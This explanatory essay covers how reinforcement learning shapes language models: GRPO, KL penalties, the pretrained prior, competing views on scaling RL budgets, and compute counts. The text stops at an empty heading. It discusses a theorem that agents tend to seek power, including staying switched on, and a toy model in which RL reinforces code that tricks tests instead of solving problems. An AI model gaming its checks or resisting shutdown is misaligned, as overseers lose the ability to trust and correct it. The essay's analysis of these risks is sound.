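# Scaling reinforcement learning toward pretraining-sized compute budgets in language models

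## How pretraining and reinforcement learning shape a language model

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Developers train large language models in two main stages. During pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, mostly from the web. During reinforcement learning (RL), the network attempts tasks, a program or a second model scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the weights (the network's internal numbers) to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. For a long time, pretraining used almost all of the computing power. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) estimates that RL used only about 5% of the compute behind DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released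 in January 2025, and says RL's share has grown since.

### Pretraining and the base model

Take a text as a sequence of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$. The model's probability for the whole text is the product of its probabilities for each token given the tokens before it. Pretraining adjusts the weights, written $\theta$, to lower the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

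averaged over the training texts. A token to which the model gave probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and a token to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.6, so the loss is high wherever the real text took a turn that the model had rated unlikely. Nobody has to label anything, because each text supplies its own right answers.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert prompted one from Meta, Llama 3.1 405B Base, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The output began with George W. Bush and continued with the governor of Florida, an executive order and some calendar facts about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model trained further after pretraining, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped. The further training changed what followed the name, which both models got right.

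For any prompt, the base model defines a probability distribution over all possible outputs, called the pretrained prior. Given a maths problem, it puts some probability on correct solutions, some on plausible wrong ones, and some on text that moves on to another problem. RL on language models depends on this starting point far more than RL does elsewhere. A thermostat that can only switch on or off can learn a sensible rule by starting with random actions, but a language model that emitted random tokens would practically never write a correct proof, so it would have no reward to learn from.

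Many developers add a shorter stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning, called supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example questions and answers with the same next-token loss as pretraining. DeepSeek skipped this stage for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a sibling of R1.

### One step of reinforcement learning

Once RL begins, researchers call the model a policy, which is a rule that gives each possible output a probability for a given prompt. A widely used algorithm for training the policy is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024).

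The policy first generates several complete attempts at the same prompt, called rollouts. They differ because the policy samples each token at random from its own probabilities. A checker then scores every rollout. In RL with verifiable rewards, the checker is a program, such as a test suite for code or a comparison with a known answer in maths. *DAPO* (2025), an open RL system from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, gives a reward of 1 when the final answer matches and −1 when it does not. *DAPO* also rewrites its maths problems to have whole-number answers, because a program can easily parse a formula incorrectly. If the original answer had the form $(a+\sqrt{b})/c$, the answer to the revised problem is $a+b+c$.

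The next step is to compute the advantage, which measures how much better a rollout did than the others in its group. In the simplest version, it is the rollout's reward minus the group's mean reward. Suppose the policy makes four attempts at a problem, one succeeds, and the checker gives 1 for success and 0 for failure. The mean reward is 0.25, so the successful rollout has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure has an advantage of −0.25.

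Last, the algorithm changes the weights to raise the probability of every token in the successful rollout, in the context where that token occurred, and to lower the probability of the tokens in the three failures. Each failure gets a third of the weight that the success gets. Because the checker looked only at the final answer, GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, whether it belongs to a decisive line of reasoning or a pointless aside. Useful habits become more likely only because, over many prompts, they appear more often in the successes than in the failures.

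GRPO as DeepSeek first stated it also divides by the group's standard deviation. Written at the level of whole rollouts, the algorithm maximises

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}.$$

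Here $G$ is the number of rollouts, $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, and $A_i$ is its advantage. The ratio $\rho_i$ is the rollout's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. The term with $\beta$ is the KL penalty, explained below.

In the example the standard deviation is 0.43, so dividing by it gives advantages of 1.73 for the success and −0.58 for each failure. The division matters more when successes are rare. One success among 64 rollouts has an advantage of 0.98 before the division and 7.9 after. Lambert describes a variant, Dr. GRPO, that drops the division because it gives more weight to questions on which nearly all rollouts score alike. He adds that dropping it has a drawback, since a hard question with a single success may be the kind worth learning from.

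The ratio $\rho_i$ is needed because developers usually make several updates from one large batch of rollouts. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero's policy produced 8,192 rollouts at a time, which the developers split into 16 batches of 512 (16 rollouts for each of 32 questions), with one update per batch. By the sixteenth update, the policy differed slightly from the one that had produced the rollouts, and the ratio corrects for that difference. The clip then limits how far a single batch can move the policy. *DAPO* calculates that with the common setting $\varepsilon = 0.2$, an output with probability 0.01 is not reinforced further once it reaches 0.012, while an output at 0.9 has no effective ceiling. The whole R1-Zero run made 10,400 updates, using about 5.3 million rollouts, each up to 32,768 tokens long and, late in the run, up to 65,536.

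When all the rollouts for a prompt get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt provides no learning signal. RL therefore depends on what the pretrained model can already do. If the policy solves a problem once in a hundred attempts, a group of four rollouts contains a success about 4% of the time, a group of 16 (the size in R1-Zero) about 15%, and a group of 64 (the size in *DeepSeekMath*) about 47%. If the policy never solves the problem, no group size helps. RL can amplify only behavior that appears in the samples, though that behavior also changes as training goes on.

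### KL divergence and the anchor

To say how far RL has moved a policy, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same outputs,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{y} P(y)\,\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}.$$

KL divergence is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. For example, if a model answers a question correctly 25% of the time before RL and 75% of the time after, the divergence of the new policy from the old is $0.75 \log 3 + 0.25 \log \tfrac{1}{3}$, or 0.55 nats, when we consider only whether the answer is right or wrong.

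The KL divergence between the trained policy and the original model depends on which distribution comes first. RL usually puts the trained policy first, so the divergence rises steeply when the policy assigns substantial probability to an output that the original model almost never produced. An output whose probability rises from 0.001 to 0.5 contributes 3.1 nats by itself. Dropping an output that the original model often produced adds much less.

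The penalised objective of RL subtracts this divergence from the reward:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the expected reward of an output $y$ for a prompt $x$. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy, often of the model at the start of RL, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for each nat of divergence from it. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference model, even when moving further away would earn more reward. DeepSeek set $\beta$ to 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and to 0.001 for R1-Zero.

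Developers began using the penalty in language models when training them on human preferences. People cannot score millions of outputs, so developers ask them to compare a limited number and train a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. The reward model works fairly well on text similar to what people rated. Its scores mean little on very different text, and without the penalty, an optimiser will find strange outputs that happen to score well. Lambert mentions symptoms such as repeated text, sudden changes of language and excessive special characters.

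This is why *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) calls the reference model the "anchor policy". It keeps the trained policy in the region where the reward model's scores can be trusted. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) gave the same reason for the penalty and added that it kept outputs varied. In a task where people judged only the style of a passage, the penalty also kept the passage coherent and on topic.

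It is less clear how much protection the KL penalty gave. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites a finding by Gao and colleagues that, at the same KL divergence from the starting model, training with a penalty produced a higher reward model score but no gain in true quality. This suggests that how far the model moved from its starting point mattered more than whether training included a penalty. A program that checks maths answers is also much harder to fool with odd text than a reward model is, and *DAPO*, like some other work on reasoning, omits the penalty.

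### Entropy and pass@k

Entropy, the sum of $-p \log p$ over a policy's options, measures how spread out its choices are. A policy that gives four answers equal probability has an entropy of 1.39 nats; if it shifts to 97% on one answer and 1% on each of the others, the entropy falls to 0.17. RL tends to lower entropy because it keeps moving probability towards whatever has already worked. *DAPO* reports that entropy fell quickly in early runs with plain GRPO, until the rollouts in some groups were nearly identical. Learning stops on those prompts because identical rollouts earn identical rewards.

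Pass@k is the share of problems a model solves in at least one of $k$ sampled attempts. A model with a 25% chance on every attempt at every problem has a pass@1 of 25% and a pass@4 of $1 - 0.75^4$, about 68%. Researchers use the measure to separate two kinds of improvement. If RL raises pass@1 but leaves pass@k unchanged at large $k$, the model has become more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes. If pass@k also rises, RL has enabled the model to solve problems it previously couldn't solve within $k$ attempts.

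*DeepSeekMath* reports an early result of this sort. On two sets of maths problems, RL improved a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy under majority voting, which takes the most common answer among the samples, but did not improve its pass@k. The paper concludes that RL raised correct answers among outputs that were already likely, without improving the model's basic abilities. The model was small and its outputs were limited to 1,024 tokens, a thirty-second of R1-Zero's starting limit, so the result is a poor guide to what a long RL run does.

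### The prior and the reward

The penalised objective has an exact solution, and it shows how the two stages combine. The best possible policy is

$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right),$$

where $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities sum to one. Each output keeps its probability under the reference model, multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward. Take again a model that is right 25% of the time, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With $\beta = 1$ the best policy is right 48% of the time, and with $\beta = 0.1$ it is right more than 99.9% of the time.

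*Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) interprets this as Bayesian inference, with the pretrained model as the prior and the reward as the evidence that updates it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* notes that with no penalty, the update is infinitely strong. The prior can still shape the result in that limit. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, as $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, the policy concentrates on the highest-reward outputs among those that the reference model supports. Two outputs with equal reward keep the same relative probability they had in the reference model. If the base model wrote one correct solution four times as often as another, so does the ideal policy, however small $\beta$ gets. A checker that looks only at the final answer would therefore leave the method, the tone and much else to the prior.

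All of this describes the endpoint of an ideal optimisation. Real runs stop before that point, and the model learns only from the rollouts sampled during training. If the developers remove the penalty, nothing in the objective keeps equally rewarded outputs in their original proportions, and those proportions can drift over the many updates of a long run. The mathematics is therefore compatible with a model that remains recognisably a product of its pretraining text, and also with one whose habits come mostly from whatever earned reward.

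Whether the prior from pretraining or the reward in RL has more influence on a model matters for alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. If the prior dominates, the sources of the model's behaviour are mostly in the text it learned from. If the reward dominates, a flaw in the checker can shape the model far more than anything in that text. While RL was a small addition to pretraining, it was reasonable to expect the prior to dominate in most respects. That may not hold when RL grows as large as pretraining.

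## Three views of what larger RL budgets will do

Researchers disagree about what will happen as developers spend more on RL, and three views cover most of the debate. On the experience view, RL becomes the main stage of training, and the reward replaces the pretrained prior as the main influence on the model's behavior. On the selection view, the prior remains the main influence because RL strengthens only what the model already produces. On the bottleneck view, money, data or suitable tasks run out, so RL stops growing before anyone learns which of the other two views is right. Few people hold any of these views without qualification, and some researchers have made arguments that support more than one.

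### The experience view

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) is the best-known case for the experience view. It was written by David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning. They predict that the data AI systems generate by acting and observing the results will come to "dwarf" the human data in today's systems.

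Silver and Sutton argue that a model can become competent at many things by imitating human text, but that such text doesn't include proofs nobody has found. They also think that developers have used up, or soon will, most of the data good enough to improve a strong model. A fixed method of producing synthetic examples would help only until the model outgrew it. They expect the model's own attempts to keep helping, because a stronger model makes better attempts and can take on harder tasks.

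Their main example from mathematics is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes proofs in a formal language that a computer can check. It started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more during RL. It then became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

Silver and Sutton care as much about where the reward comes from. A reward is "grounded" when it measures a consequence, such as whether somebody who ate a cake found it tasty. An expert's score for the recipe is not grounded, because the expert judges it before anyone has baked the cake. An agent that optimises the expert's score cannot discover a good recipe that the expert underrates, so human judgement limits what it can find. Grounded rewards remove that limit, and Silver and Sutton list dozens of possible sources, from exam results to energy consumption.

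Silver and Sutton apply the same reasoning to how models think. A model trained to reason like people of 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and people got past such explanations only by running experiments. They doubt that human language is the best medium for reasoning, and expect systems that learn from experience to find others. They acknowledge that a system that has moved away from human modes of thinking may be harder to interpret.

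The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* connects the essay to Sutton's "bitter lesson" of 2019, his claim that systems which learn with massive compute and little built-in knowledge eventually beat those that rely on human insight. Silver and Sutton do not conclude that pretraining will be superseded, though the lesson would imply it if human text counts as built-in knowledge. They want to combine the discoveries of earlier RL systems with the generality that came from human data, and AlphaProof began with human proofs. In their view, training still starts from a prior learned from human data, but that prior no longer limits what training can achieve.

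Others have put money or careers behind a similar view. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on the Dwarkesh Podcast, writes in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (2026) that AI companies are betting that training models on millions of checkable tasks in thousands of varied environments will produce general problem-solving skill. Patel doubts this but presents a good argument from the bet's supporters. They concede that training is hugely inefficient compared with human learning, but say a company pays for it once and spreads the cost over billions of uses. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, said in a 2025 episode of the podcast that RL in language models "has finally worked", though he added that only competitive programming and maths had really demonstrated it. Silver has since left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, with a reported seed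 round of about a billion dollars, according to the blog post *Era of Experience* (2026).

### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

The most striking precedent for the experience view is the history of Go programs. AlphaGo first learned to imitate moves from human games and then improved by playing against itself. DeepMind's next version, AlphaGo Zero, began with random moves, learned entirely from self-play, and became stronger than the AlphaGo that had beaten the world's best players. AlphaZero then applied the method to chess and the Japanese game shogi. Silver and Sutton stress that AlphaZero discovered new strategies in chess and Go that changed how people play.

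Language models differ from Go programs in how easily they can get a reward at the start of training, which weakens the comparison. Two Go players making random moves still finish their game, and one of them wins, so self-play produces a usable reward from the start, whereas a language model that starts by producing random tokens never gets one.

Go programs also learn from a much richer signal. Before each move, AlphaGo runs a tree search, which explores possible continuations and estimates which move is best. Patel's introduction to *Eric Jang – Building AlphaGo from scratch*, an interview with a robotics researcher who rebuilt the program, compares this with RL on a language model. The search provides a better action at every move, which the network can learn to copy. RL on a language model provides one result for the whole attempt, which makes it hard to tell which of 100,000 or more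 tokens deserve the credit.

Silver and Sutton also acknowledge that the game-playing systems worked on closed problems with one precisely defined reward, and that their methods did not carry over to open-ended, real-world problems. So the Go programs show that RL can take a policy far beyond its human starting point, given a simulator, a clear winner and a search procedure. The dispute is over whether coding, research or office work can offer anything comparable. Like the original AlphaGo, which needed human games to get started, RL on language models still starts from human data.

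### What most rewards would produce

If rewards do come to dominate, it matters what behaviour they tend to produce. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, give a mathematical answer that has worried people in AI alignment, but it depends on a condition that language models may or may not meet.

Their introductory example uses Pac-Man. The player can go left and die to a ghost, or go right and reach either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes. Death gets the 10 in two of them and a fruit gets it in the other four, so an agent that picks the most valuable outcome stays alive in four cases out of six. The agent needs no desire to survive for this to happen, because two of the three outcomes require staying alive.

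The general result replaces the agent with any decision procedure that has an adjustable parameter $\theta$, such as a reward function. Let $f(A \mid \theta)$ be the probability that the procedure ends in the set of outcomes $A$. The procedure is retargetable from $A$ to $B$ if some fixed rearrangement $\phi$ of the parameter turns every setting that favours $A$ into one that favours $B$:

$$f(A \mid \theta) > f(B \mid \theta) \;\Longrightarrow\; f(A \mid \phi\cdot\theta) < f(B \mid \phi\cdot\theta).$$

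Suppose $n$ such rearrangements exist and no two of them ever lead to the same setting. Turner and Tadepalli prove that at least $n$ times as many rearranged versions of any $\theta$ then favour $B$ as favour $A$. The proof matches each setting that favours $A$ with $n$ settings of its own that favour $B$. In the Pac-Man example, $n$ is 2.

Turner and Tadepalli say that a policy seeks power when its actions lead to states from which an agent could do well under a wide range of rewards. Staying switched on and acquiring resources are examples, because both keep many outcomes within reach. The outcomes they allow therefore tend to form the larger set.

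In this theorem, "most" means most rearrangements of a parameter, with each one weighted equally. Developers choose their rewards with some care, so the theorem does not give the probability that a real training run produces a power-seeking model. Turner and Tadepalli also note that a trained agent need not pursue its reward as a goal, since reward only shapes the network during training. They describe extending the theorem to advanced real-world agents as speculation.

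Turner and Tadepalli describe a "stubborn" procedure that fails the condition because it chooses death whatever the parameter. A weak learner can also fail it. In the game Montezuma's Revenge, an RL algorithm from 2015 called DQN explores so poorly that it never leaves the first room, so rewards for treasure in the other rooms can't affect it. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores much better, can learn to fetch whichever item earns the most. Turner and Tadepalli conclude that better RL algorithms tend to be more retargetable, since people value an RL algorithm for its ability to train agents for whatever task they choose. The experience view therefore raises an alignment worry, because more effective RL would bring language models closer to meeting the condition.

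A strong pretrained prior is one reason they might not meet it, as the formula for the ideal penalised policy shows. Suppose a reference model stops when told to 98% of the time and has two ways of carrying on, at 1% each. Rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0 can be assigned to these three behaviours in six orders. With $\beta = 1$, the trained policy is most likely to stop in all six, and it still stops about 96% of the time when stopping has a reward of 0, so it behaves like the stubborn procedure. With $\beta = 0.1$, it is most likely to carry on in four of the six orders, as in Pac-Man.

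The protection in this example needs a prior that is both strong and benign. A reference model that already preferred to carry on would meet the condition trivially. The protection also needs something to keep the policy near the prior, such as a KL penalty, which some developers of reasoning models have weakened or dropped. That leaves the obstacle that kept DQN in the first room, which is that a model can't be rewarded for a behaviour it never tries during training.

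### The selection view

The selection view starts from that obstacle. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), Patel describes RL as a way to make synthetic data, in which developers spend compute to find good attempts for the model to learn from. Patel argues that developers also need enormous quantities of examples from human experts, because the model must already give the correct solution some probability. *Lecture 5: The Rise of Reasoning Models*, from the course that accompanies Lambert's book, reports that several sources suggest RL for reasoning became practical only with base models from about 2024 onwards, once they had passed a minimum level of ability.

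Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of the open-model developer Zyphra, explains in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) why RL would depend so heavily on its starting point. Millidge first asks how RL can take a model from barely managing a task to near-perfect success within a few hundred or a few thousand steps when it gets so little information. Pretraining gets information from every token, but a pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit, however long the attempt. At that rate, the 5.3 million rollouts of the R1-Zero run supplied at most 5.3 million bits, or about two-thirds of a megabyte.

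Millidge's explanation, which he calls speculative, is that the few bits from RL all concern success at the task, while most of what a model learns in pretraining concerns incidental matters, such as which of two synonyms comes next. He notes that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts token by token works less well than RL, even though imitation supplies far more information per attempt. A small amount of relevant information is enough when the base model is already close to the desired behaviour, but not to teach a model language from scratch. In his account, RL can move the network's weights only a short distance, though in a very precise direction.

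Developers shorten that distance with mid-training, a stage between pretraining and RL in which the model still predicts tokens, but on data that resembles the RL tasks. Web text contains few examples of someone working through a long job with software tools, so mid-training adds them until the model succeeds often enough for RL to begin. If Millidge is right, much of the apparent effect of RL comes from choosing better text beforehand.

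Millidge returned to the point in September 2026 in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), a discussion with John Schulman, chief scientist at Thinking Machines and a co-founder of OpenAI, and Charlie O'Neill, head of model training at Baseten. According to Zhang Yaqi's summary for the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn, *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from RSI?"), Millidge said that mid-training takes a model 80% of the way to its final state after RL. That figure is only an impression, since it comes with no unit of distance. He also said that gains from training on the same base model eventually level off, which is why developers keep training new ones. O'Neill said that RL changes the weights very little, so the model keeps its earlier abilities but gains only limited new knowledge.

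Experiments in which RL improves pass@1 but not pass@k, such as the early one in *DeepSeekMath*, also fit the selection view.

The alignment version of the view concerns habits as well as abilities. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, uses the term "pre-RL alignment checkpoint" for the alignment-relevant properties a model has just before heavy RL begins. One of its themes is that RL has rich-get-richer dynamics, in which behaviours that are common at the start gain the most.

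The simplest mathematical model of RL shows how that can happen. Let a policy choose among a fixed list of behaviours, each with a score $z_i$, where a higher score means a higher probability $p_i$ (specifically, $p_i \propto e^{z_i}$). On average, training changes the scores at the rate

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = p_i\,(r_i - \bar r),$$

where $r_i$ is the behaviour's reward and $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward. Suppose that a coding model writes a proper solution 20% of the time, writes code that merely tricks the tests 2% of the time, and otherwise fails. If both of the first two pass the tests and earn a reward of 1, the average reward is 0.22. The score for proper solutions rises at a rate of 0.156 and the score for tricks at 0.0156. The ratio between them started at ten to one and keeps growing. In the ideal penalised solution it would have stayed at ten to one, so a real run can strengthen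 the prior's preferences as well as preserve them.

This is encouraging only as long as solving problems properly earns as much reward as cheating. When problems are too hard for the model to solve properly, only cheating earns reward, so the same equation favours cheating.

The weak point of the selection view is the word "already", because what the policy samples changes during training. Suppose solving a problem takes two unusual habits that each appear independently in one attempt in a thousand. The base model combines them once in a million attempts. If one habit earns some reward by itself and RL raises it to 50%, the combination appears once in 2,000 attempts, and RL can reinforce that next. AlphaZero learned only from moves it had tried, and it went from random to superhuman play. So the fact that RL can only reinforce what the policy samples doesn't limit a long run to what the base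 model could do. To show that a long run is limited in this way, a supporter of the selection view also has to show that useful intermediate steps rarely earn rewards, or that something else keeps the policy close to where it began.

Small changes in the weights would not be enough to show that, because, as Millidge himself notes, a small change in a large model's weights can produce a large change in its policy. He also says that language-model RL does not *yet* have to explore, because developers fill the gaps with better mid-training data.

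Patel's position falls between the experience and selection views. In an earlier episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast, reflecting on an interview with Sutton, he called imitation a form of RL in which each episode lasts one token, and compared human data to fossil fuels, which will run out but were not a dead end. He expects language models to reach human-level general intelligence first and then build successors of the kind Sutton has in mind. If so, the experience view describes those successors rather than today's systems, which fit the selection view.

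### The bottleneck view

Both of those views assume that developers can keep finding good uses for RL compute. Patel doubts this in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. He notes that models have improved much more slowly at computer use, the ability to operate websites and applications as a person does, than at coding, even though a program can easily check whether an agent ordered the right item from a shop. Patel allows that other causes may contribute, such as the scarcity of good visual data in pretraining, but he thinks people underrate the need for RL tasks to be "grindable" as well as checkable, meaning that thousands of copies of an agent can attempt the same task from the same starting state. A developer can copy a code repository a thousand times, but Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents going through its checkout.

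Developers work around this by building replicas of websites. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that a replica usually costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds. Even 500 replicas would cost only $10 million, and a developer can reuse them for later models, so their cost is unlikely to stop RL from scaling. Patel himself expects rapid progress on computer use once AI systems can build accurate replicas.

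His stronger examples are tasks that nobody can replicate, such as starting a business, winning a court case or helping a candidate win an election. The results depend on how the real world responds and may take months or years. Nobody can rerun an election a thousand times to find out which decision mattered, so RL methods that need thousands of attempts lack the data to learn from. People manage in such fields because they can learn from very few examples.

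In *RLVR might be disproportionately bad at science*, Patel argues that experiments can check scientific theories, but often far too late. Ancient critics rejected the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun because the nearer stars would then appear to shift position over the year, which astronomers first measured in 1838. Even a prompt result can mislead. In 1846 astronomers found Neptune where Newton's theory required an unseen planet to explain oddities in the orbit of Uranus. The same reasoning about Mercury's orbit led them to look for a planet called Vulcan, which does not exist. Einstein's general relativity explained Mercury's orbit in 1915. A reward for successful predictions would have reinforced the reasoning that found Neptune, without indicating that it would fail for Mercury.

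Human expertise is another scarce input. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel estimates that teaching a model each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who write example answers, scoring guides and explanations of their reasoning. The firms that supply this material and the accompanying environments already earn billions of dollars a year. Compute is also expensive, and the philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* that RL yields far less information per unit of compute than pretraining.

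These shortages would matter less if skills learned in replicable environments carried over to the rest of the world. Patel considers this an open empirical question, but he takes a discouraging hint from Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, who told him that models trained on short contexts may get worse when they serve long ones. Patel admits he may be reading too much into the remark. It is weak evidence because Amodei was talking about context length, not skill transfer.

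In the September discussion, Patel asked practitioners for the most likely technical reason if superintelligent AI has not transformed the world by 2036. Millidge described systems that excel at anything people turn into a benchmark or a training environment but still fall short in the real world. He called this unlikely and said that RL already generalises in practice. Schulman agreed with the general picture and added that weak judgement and poor self-checking keep holding models back, so a model that writes far more code than a person does not make a researcher a hundred times more productive. O'Neill wondered how far today's combination of transformers (the standard network design for language models) and RL is from the best learner a chip could run. All three were explaining a hypothetical failure, so their answers are not forecasts that RL will stall.

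Patel's remedy would also remove the bottleneck. He estimates that 30–50% of an AI company's compute goes to serving users, and the models currently learn almost nothing from that work. He wants them to learn on the job and store the lessons in their weights. This is close to Silver and Sutton's "stream" of experience, in which an agent keeps learning over months or years. If developers make it work, every deployment will become a source of training experience, and training on reward will have far more opportunity to reshape the model than it does in any replica of a website.

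### Four questions on which the views part

Much of this debate rests on analogy and reasoning about mechanisms. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) finds that qualitative arguments also currently dominate the debate over why RL makes some traits more common. Answers to four factual questions would do more to distinguish between the three views.

**How large are RL budgets next to pretraining budgets?** On the experience view, RL's share of compute must keep growing until RL is the main stage, while the bottleneck view predicts that the share will stall. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) says that the resources needed for a complete frontier effort after pretraining are rising fast enough to shut people out, much as pretraining did in early 2023. That suggests growth, but RL's share also depends on how fast pretraining grows and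 on whether the budgets are measured in operations, chip-hours or dollars.

If performance approaches an asymptote as RL compute grows, the important question is what determines its height. The selection view predicts that a better base model will raise the asymptote but more RL on the same base will not. On the experience view, harder tasks and better rewards should keep raising it. If performance levelled off early on every base model, developers would have little reason to buy more RL, which would support the bottleneck view.

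It is unclear how to split a fixed budget between pretraining and RL to get the best model. Developers may have increased RL spending because RL is new and fashionable, or because it is the best use of the next dollar. If the best RL share rises as total budgets grow, the economics favour the experience view. If RL keeps needing stronger base models, pretraining will keep a large share of the budget however much developers spend.

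**Does the trained policy keep moving away from the base model?** This question bears most directly on whether the prior or the reward shapes behaviour, and the answer could be yes or no even if RL budgets become enormous. KL divergence might keep rising throughout a long run, as the experience view suggests, or it might flatten while the reward still improves, perhaps because RL on a model's own samples tends to find solutions that require only small changes. Total KL divergence can also mislead, because a model could change a lot in how it works through algebra and hardly at all in how it treats the people it works for.

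## How large RL budgets are next to pretraining budgets

To compare RL and pretraining budgets, researchers count the multiplications and additions, often called FLOPs, in each training run. These operations make up nearly all of a language model's computation. Their total depends on how many tokens the run processes and how many of its weights the model uses for each token.

A model's active parameters are the weights it uses to process a given token. Many large models have far fewer active parameters than total parameters, because they contain many small sub-networks and send each token through only a few. DeepSeek-V3's base model was the starting point for R1-Zero. According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token.

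### Counting operations

Let $N$ be the number of active parameters. When the model processes a token, each active weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a forward pass costs about $2N$ operations. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change and costs about $4N$. Pretraining on $D$ tokens therefore takes about

$$C_{\text{pre}} \approx 6ND.$$

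In RL, generating a rollout costs $2N$ per token, because the model only runs forward. Updating the weights on that rollout costs $6N$ per token, as in pretraining. With a KL penalty, the reference model also has to score the rollout, which adds another $2N$. Let $G$ be the number of tokens the policy generates, $T$ the number it trains on, and $S$ the number the reference model scores. Then

$$C_{\text{RL}} \approx (2G + 6T + 2S)\,N.$$

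An RL run that trains on everything it generates and has no reference model uses $8N$ FLOPs per rollout token. It matches pretraining compute, an RL share of 50%, when the number of rollout tokens reaches three-quarters of $D$. This threshold doesn't depend on model size, because both stages train the same network.

Pretraining DeepSeek-V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens took about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations. Matching that compute in RL would take about 11 trillion rollout tokens. At 10,000 tokens per rollout, that is 1.1 billion rollouts, or about 34,000 RL steps of 32,768 rollouts each. Scoring every rollout with a reference model lowers the total from 11 trillion to 8.9 trillion tokens, because each token requires more compute. Discarding half the rollouts before the update, without a reference model, raises it from 11 trillion to 17.8 trillion.

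Under the length limits in *DeepSeek-R1*, R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts contained at most 0.21 trillion tokens, less than a fortieth of the number needed to match pretraining compute.

Parity would also need a great many tasks. R1-Zero's run used 32 questions per step and went through its questions 1.6 times, which implies about 208,000 distinct questions. With the same 16 rollouts per question and the same repetition, 1.1 billion rollouts would need about 43 million questions. Longer tasks would reduce that number. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor and trains its own coding models, reports in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that rollouts can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. At 200,000 tokens each, parity would take 55 million rollouts and about 2 million questions. But each of these longer tasks is harder to build than a maths problem with a known answer.

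Time is another constraint, because each batch of rollouts should come from a recent version of the policy. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* reports that DeepSeek-V3 generates 60 tokens per second. At that speed, a 10,000-token rollout takes nearly three minutes, so generating rollouts for 34,000 sequential steps would take about 65 days, however many chips the developer had. V3's whole pretraining run took less than two months. The steps would take even longer in practice, because each would have to wait for its slowest rollout.

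Cursor avoids much of this waiting by running generation and training at the same time on separate machines. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the machines that generate rollouts can switch to newer weights partway through a rollout. But a rollout may then come from a mixture of slightly outdated policies, which can make training less stable.

The $2N$ counting rule becomes less accurate as rollouts get longer, because it leaves out most of the compute used by attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the tokens before it. That compute grows with the length of the text. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that with a million tokens of context, the larger V4 model needs only 27% of the operations per token that DeepSeek-V3.2 needs, because it uses a more efficient form of attention. The $2N$ rule would predict that V4 needs more operations, since it has more active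 parameters. The rule is a reasonable approximation for rollouts of 10,000 tokens, but it can understate RL compute considerably for very long agent tasks.

### Operations, chip-hours and dollars

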